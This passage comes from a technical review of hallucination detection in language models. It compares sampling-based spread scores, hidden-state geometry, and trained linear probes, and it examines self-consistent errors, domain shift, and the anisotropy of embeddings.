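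Scoring 20 answers took 1.8 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 302 seconds for LUQ. Both methods also need time to generate the answers. The project page for *Embedding Trust* recommends about ten samples, since more add little. Most embedding models also performed about as well on texts of 125 words as on texts of 1,000.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Sampling can reveal an error only if the answers vary. Asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the Detroit Red Wings" in every sample, although the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The EigenScore was −2.63, the same as for "electors", a correct answer to a different question.

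Long answers can fail in a similar way. For GPT-4.1 Mini's texts on TriviaQA topics, semantic isotropy explained at most 14% of the variation in factuality, and 3% or less with 10 of the 13 embedding models. Its isotropy scores were also lower and closer together than those of the other generators. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a stronger model to compare texts on 50 topics where all the generators had low factuality. It described GPT-4.1 Mini's texts as more polished and consistently structured. The researchers suggest that this uniform style keeps the embeddings close together even when the facts are wrong.

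Style can't be the whole explanation, because the score worked well for the same model's biographies. Bhardwaj and colleagues also mention ambiguous topic names, but they did not test how much of the failure this ambiguity explains. For example, if every sample described Mercury the planet while the reference document described the element, the samples would agree closely and still get a low factuality rating.

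They expect the signal to disappear when a model repeats the same error in every sample, but consider this extremely rare in long texts. That is plausible for a whole text, which contains dozens of claims, but a single false claim could still recur in every sample while the rest of the text varied.

When answers are short, models repeat the same error often enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and also took the model's most likely answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer.

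Sampling detectors could therefore miss a larger share of errors as models grow. For example, if a small model makes 30 varying and 5 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger model makes 10 and 5, the self-consistent share of errors rises from 14% to 33%.

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four models and two datasets. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Such low values are almost inevitable, because self-consistent errors by definition barely vary, while some correct answers do. A better formula for the spread would not help, because EigenScore, effective rank and semantic isotropy also measure agreement among the sampled answers.

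A second model may help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing the two models' answers could therefore expose many errors that repeated samples from either one would miss.

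## What do the geometric scores respond to besides falsehood, and what do they add?

False answers often differ from true ones in length, wording or subject, and any of these differences can change the geometry of the hidden states. Yeats and colleagues tried to separate these effects by writing answers from a template and varying one property at a time.

### Template answers with one fault each

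The test used 550 questions: 400 multiplications, 70 about the year of a historical event, and 80 about how often a word occurs in a list. Each correct answer repeats the question and gives the number, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Yeats and colleagues recorded the hidden states and attention weights of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed the questions and the answers, which it had not written itself.

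They computed the Hidden Score, the Attention Score and matrix entropy. Matrix entropy is the same entropy of eigenvalues that semantic isotropy uses, but computed from the dot products between all pairs of tokens and not divided by its maximum. The table gives AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with the three subjects pooled and each score measured at its best layer. A higher score always counted as a sign of hallucination.

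| Fault | Most severe version | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Number far from the correct one | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Underconfident | "not" before the number | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Irrelevant | Prompt asks about another subject | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Incoherent | Three wrong answers, then the correct one | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incomplete | Answer stops after 70% of its length | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

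The Hidden Score and the Attention Score detected incorrectness, the fault that matters most here, less well than any other fault except incoherence, for which both scores moved in the wrong direction. Some of the other labels are also doubtful. An answer that says the result "is not 2438" is labelled hesitant but is false, and an answer that stops 70% of the way through usually ends before giving the number, so it makes no false claim.

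The high values for irrelevance may come from the template. There, a sound answer repeats the question word for word, so many of its token vectors have a close match in the prompt, which keeps the volume small. If the prompt asks something else, those matches disappear and the volume grows. The Hidden Score's 0.94 came from the first layer, where hidden states depend mostly on the words themselves. Real answers seldom repeat the whole question, so this result may not hold for them.

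Repetition can also explain the results for incoherence. The most severe version contains nearly the same sentence four times, and near-duplicate vectors add almost nothing to the volume. This lowers the Hidden Score, which ranked almost every incoherent answer as sounder than the correct ones. The Attention Score probably falls because each token in a longer text has more tokens to attend to and gives less weight to itself. Matrix entropy has a maximum of log m for m tokens, so it can be higher in a longer text.

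Repeating the *correct* answer four times would have shown whether the scores respond to contradiction or only to repetition and length, but Yeats and colleagues did not report that test. Without it, the perfect result for matrix entropy is weak evidence that the score detects incoherence.

### Why pooling subjects hides the signal

The scores can do much better within a single subject. The Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.92 for multiplication answers that were off by 100 to 999, and 0.88 even for those off by 1 to 9. Its AUROC was only 0.69 for large errors in historical dates and 0.53 for word counts. With the subjects pooled, it was 0.57.

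This drop is called domain shift: the score's typical level varies between subjects by more than it varies between true and false answers. Suppose that the three subjects have equal numbers of answers and that their scores don't overlap at all. A third of all pairs of hallucinated and sound answers then come from the same subject. In the other two thirds, the answer from the higher-scoring subject always wins, whether it is true or false, so these pairs contribute 0.5 on average. The pooled AUROC is then

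pooled AUROC = (average within-subject AUROC)/3 + (2/3) × 0.5.

For all three scores, this simple calculation comes close to the observed result for large errors.

| Score | Multiplication | History | Counting | Expected when pooled | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Attention Score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

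The match is only approximate evidence because the best layer was 30 or 31 for multiplication but mostly 14 to 16 for history and counting. It still suggests that the subject determined the scores almost completely. A chatbot that applied one threshold to every conversation would mostly flag certain topics.

### Comparing an answer with altered copies of itself

Yeats and colleagues propose to remove domain shift by comparing each answer with slightly different versions of the same text. In their test, they added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer and computed the score for all six copies. If the copies have an average score of μ and a standard deviation of s, the normalised score is

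normalised score = (score of the original − μ)/s.

The altered copies share the original's subject, wording and length, so comparing their scores with the original's largely cancels the effects of these features. A correct answer should score lower than its altered copies, while a wrong one should score about the same as them. With subjects pooled, the AUROC for small errors rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the Hidden Score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the Attention Score.

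The method doesn't require the correct answer, but it does require knowing which tokens contain the claim and which alternatives are plausible. Both are easy to identify for integers. For a question about who discovered a chemical element, the alternatives could be rival chemists or random names, and a wrong but plausible chemist might look correct when compared with random names. The method also takes seven passes through the model instead of one.

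The test suited the method unusually well. The small counting errors were always off by one, so one of the six copies always contained the correct count. A copy also contained the correct number for about three in five of the small date errors and one in three of the small multiplication errors. A correct copy lowers the average, which makes the original look worse. For wrong answers to open questions, the altered copies would rarely include the correct answer.

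A simpler detector could use the same copies to check whether the model gives the stated number a higher probability than neighbouring numbers. Yeats and colleagues did not test this, so the 0.96 shows that a close comparison is useful, but not that geometry in particular is.

### Directions that fail on other datasets

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar failure with a different kind of vector. The method uses a separate embedding model to turn the question and the answer into vectors q and r of length 1, and takes the direction from one to the other:

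d = (r − q)/‖r − q‖.

The reference direction is the average of d over many trusted pairs, and a new answer's score is the cosine between its d and that direction. The subtraction cancels any offset that the embedding model adds to every text, so a cone in the embedding model should matter little.

When the reference direction came from the same dataset as the test examples, the AUROC was 0.99 for HaluEval questions, 0.76 for TruthfulQA and 0.68 for HaluEval dialogues. (The range of 0.76 to 0.99 in the paper's abstract leaves out the dialogues.) When the direction came from a different dataset, the AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.61 and averaged 0.50. The three reference directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.07.

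Marín calls these datasets domains, but they differ both in subject and in how their false answers were produced. For HaluEval, researchers instructed a language model to invent plausible falsehoods. Marín suggests that a detector may learn the style of these invented answers, and wrote 142 question-and-answer pairs by hand to check. One false answer gave the full name of the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, as "Federal Department of Inflation Control". A single direction taken from HaluEval separated the handwritten false answers from sound ones in finance, medicine and law, with an AUROC of 0.96.

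But style also confounds the new test, because a person wrote the false answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the sound ones. A score that distinguishes human from machine writing would therefore do well too.

The taxonomy has three types of hallucination: ignoring the supplied context, inventing foreign content, and getting a detail wrong within the right topic. Marín argues that embeddings can't reveal the third type because they represent which words occur together, not which claims are true. This is plausible for two sentences that differ in one number. Marín's evidence is an AUROC of 0.478 on TruthfulQA, but that figure comes from another measure, the angle between question and answer. The direction-based score reached 0.76 on the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't establish that embeddings can't reveal the third type.

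### When the test favours a trained probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes hidden states as input and, unlike the Hidden Score or EigenScore, needs labelled examples. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared probes with EigenScore on four datasets, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, and EigenScore's ranged from 0.43 to 0.53.

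This comparison reveals almost nothing about EigenScore. The datasets typically supply a true and a false answer to the same question. The probe reads the hidden state of the supplied answer, whereas EigenScore samples ten new answers to the question and never uses the supplied one. Both answers therefore get the same EigenScore, apart from sampling noise, so the AUROC has to be about 0.5 even if the score measures uncertainty perfectly. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and attributes EigenScore's poor results to it.

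Supplied answers can also make probes look better than they would be in use. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (*PARALLAX*, 2026) ran 22 detectors on six datasets. Their own probe, which uses changes in the hidden state between layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval with supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. They also report that a simple comparison of wording reached 0.98 on HaluEval, but that control is less convincing because it uses the reference answer, which a real detector would not have.

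Hussain and Kantarcioglu class HaluBench as freely generated text. On that dataset, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.50 and an established linear probe had 0.91. On RAGTruth, the same probe had 0.46. They conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table gives 0.78 for a classifier trained on how much each coordinate varies across ten sampled answers. If that entry is correct, a trained measure of spread was by far the best detector on the hardest dataset. However, the paper's text never mentions the result, so it could be an error.

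### A shift in position instead of a change in spread

If probes can detect false answers, the next question is what they detect. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, took the last token's hidden state from true and false supplied answers, using three models and three datasets. They computed the average for each group, μ_true and μ_false, and the difference between them:

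δ = μ_false − μ_true.

Reducing each hidden state to its position along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while a linear probe on all coordinates reached 0.952. When Lee and colleagues removed the component along δ from every hidden state and trained a probe on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that δ is necessary for detection.

However, the collapse was inevitable because removing δ gives both groups the same average. The best-fitting logistic regression (the type of linear probe they used) then has weights of zero, whatever other differences remain. Only a non-linear classifier could have found those differences. A second experiment provides better evidence. A small neural network trained on the complete hidden states did no better than the linear probe, and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.002 for every model and dataset.

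The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 is a consequence of anisotropy, in the sense of uneven variance. If the hidden states within each group varied equally in all directions, δ itself would be the best direction for separating them. Otherwise, the best direction is

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy directions. In two dimensions, suppose that δ = (1, 1), the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and both groups are normally distributed. Projecting onto δ gives an AUROC of 0.56, because the first axis contributes mostly noise. The adjusted direction, (0.01, 1), gives 0.76.

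Σ is hard to estimate from only a few thousand examples in about 4,000 dimensions. A version of this formula designed for such cases raised the average AUROC to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap. Most of what the full probe adds therefore seems to come from handling uneven noise around a simple shift.

This would explain why scores based on spread do so poorly. Moving a whole group of vectors by the same amount doesn't change the distances within the group, just as moving the shifted set leaves its IsoScore at 1. In these tests, the shift accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, so it would hardly change a score dominated by the directions with the most variance.

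Lee and colleagues also tested two geometric detectors, but neither test was fair. LLM-Check scored exactly 0.500 on all three datasets, which suggests that it gave every text the same score. The stored data contained only one hidden state per text, so there was no spread across tokens to measure. EigenScore averaged 0.565, but it is meant for several sampled answers, and this test used supplied ones.

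The shift also depends heavily on the data. Its directions in different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B, the direction learned from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477, about chance, on 817 answers the model wrote itself. The shift could partly reflect how the supplied answers were worded. Length alone gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61, so it is an unlikely explanation, but other differences in style could contribute.

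### What hidden states add to the model's output

A detector with a high AUROC can still be redundant if the answer's text and probabilities already contain the same information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to output signals. Their baseline combined the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and confidence signals that included token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They then added a linear probe on the hidden states and tested both versions on the same data.

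In one task, models had to recall the official identifiers of software weaknesses and attack techniques from their descriptions. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions about computer security. For these, the table uses the baseline version that includes both the chosen option and the model's full response.

| Task | Model | Output signals | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
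|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states had a higher AUROC on identifiers than on multiple choice, but adding them to the output signals helped less on identifiers. Li and colleagues point out that the baseline there left little room for improvement. Relative to the room available, the gains on the two tasks were similar. Adding hidden states closed 14% of the distance to a perfect score on identifiers and 17% on multiple choice for Llama, and 14% and 16% for Qwen. On these tasks, hidden states contain a modest amount of information that the output signals lack.

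The identifier baseline may be unrealistically strong. A classifier given only Qwen's identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983, but the same identifier could occur in both the training and test data, so the classifier could have memorised which made-up identifiers the model tends to produce. Hidden states might add more when the identifiers are new, but Li and colleagues say their data can't show this.

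On multiple choice, the probe alone was slightly better than the whole baseline for both models, and it needs no repeated samples. Where labelled examples exist, it could replace several signals that take more compute, even if it adds little to them.

These results come from a trained probe rather than a measure of spread. None of these studies added the Hidden Score, the D-Score or EigenScore to a baseline this strong. Perplexity alone beat EigenScore on average in *OpenHalDet*, so there is little reason to expect a larger gain from these scores.

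### Is a more anisotropic model more likely to hallucinate?

All of these detectors compare answers from the same model. None of the studies described here tests whether models with a narrower cone hallucinate more often.

In *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, Korun (2026) divided the input embeddings of 11 small transformers into 40 clusters each and predicted three types of hallucination. In centre-drift, a vague prompt leads to generic text. In wrong-well convergence, the model settles on the wrong meaning. In a coverage gap, the prompt combines ideas that did not appear together in the model's training data.

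In nine of the models, the length of a word's embedding varied with the word's rarity along a clear curve. The exceptions were ALBERT, whose embeddings have only 128 dimensions, and MiniLM, whose embeddings are nearly isotropic (mean cosine 0.01, compared with 0.42 for BERT). Korun predicts that models like these are more prone to centre-drift, so in this theory a nearly isotropic embedding table is a risk factor.

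The argument behind the prediction is weak. If embedding length no longer indicates that a word is generic, centre-drift becomes harder to detect, but not necessarily more frequent. The prediction would also be hard to test on these models, because nine of the 11 are encoders, which don't normally generate text. And the geometry of input embeddings doesn't determine the geometry of the hidden states.

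In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) looked for the three types in the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2. He used 15 prompts for each type, such as "The" for centre-drift and "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" for a coverage gap, and repeated the generation 20 times. In the last layer, the cosine similarity between a hidden state and its closest cluster centre averaged about 0.993 for all three types. Even the strangest prompts did not noticeably move the hidden states out of GPT-2's very narrow cone. This is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar questions push hidden states out of the cone, at least in this model.

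Coverage-gap prompts produced shorter vectors than the other two types in 19 of the 20 runs, but the difference from either type was statistically significant in at most four runs. The other two types could not be distinguished from each other. Treating every token as an independent observation made significant results 4 to 16 times as common, because tokens generated from the same prompt resemble one another. The D-Score and Hidden Score avoid this problem by giving each text a single score.

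### Correcting the cone before detection

A few tests of whether removing anisotropy helps a detector have given mixed results. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, whitened GPT-2's hidden states and doubled the number of prompts to 30 per hallucination type. The highest cosine similarity with a cluster centre then followed the predicted order, averaging 0.180 for wrong-well prompts, 0.172 for centre-drift and 0.168 for coverage gaps. The difference between wrong-well and coverage-gap prompts was significant in 8 of 20 runs after correction for multiple tests.

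Whitening may have helped a difference appear, but the larger number of prompts could also explain it. These effects are also fragile. An entropy measure separated centre-drift from coverage gaps in 13 of 20 runs with 15 prompts per type, but in only one with 30. The experiments do not test the detection of falsehood, because the labels describe the prompts and Korun did not judge whether the generated text was true.

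Lee and colleagues did use true and false answers, and whitening lowered their probe's AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790. This is probably because whitening magnifies noise. Drift could not have affected either result much, since they had already subtracted the mean and rescaled each coordinate before training.

Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026) had more success with a related problem, detecting texts that don't belong to a given collection. In *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, a simple correction to text embeddings significantly improved detection. Many standard detection methods rely on distances, which a few dominant directions can distort. But a hallucination need not be unusual in this sense, since a false date can occur in an ordinary sentence.

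Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the link between anisotropy and hallucination directly. Their dispersion loss raised the TruthfulQA score by 7.4 points, but that result comes from one pair of models and one benchmark.

A proper test would be to train several pairs of models on the same data, one model in each pair with a loss term that spreads the hidden states and one without, and compare how often they give false answers to open questions. The comparison would also need to include prediction loss, because a model that predicts text better may make fewer factual errors for reasons unrelated to its geometry. For detectors, the simplest missing experiment is to compute the D-Score on the same answers with and without centring.
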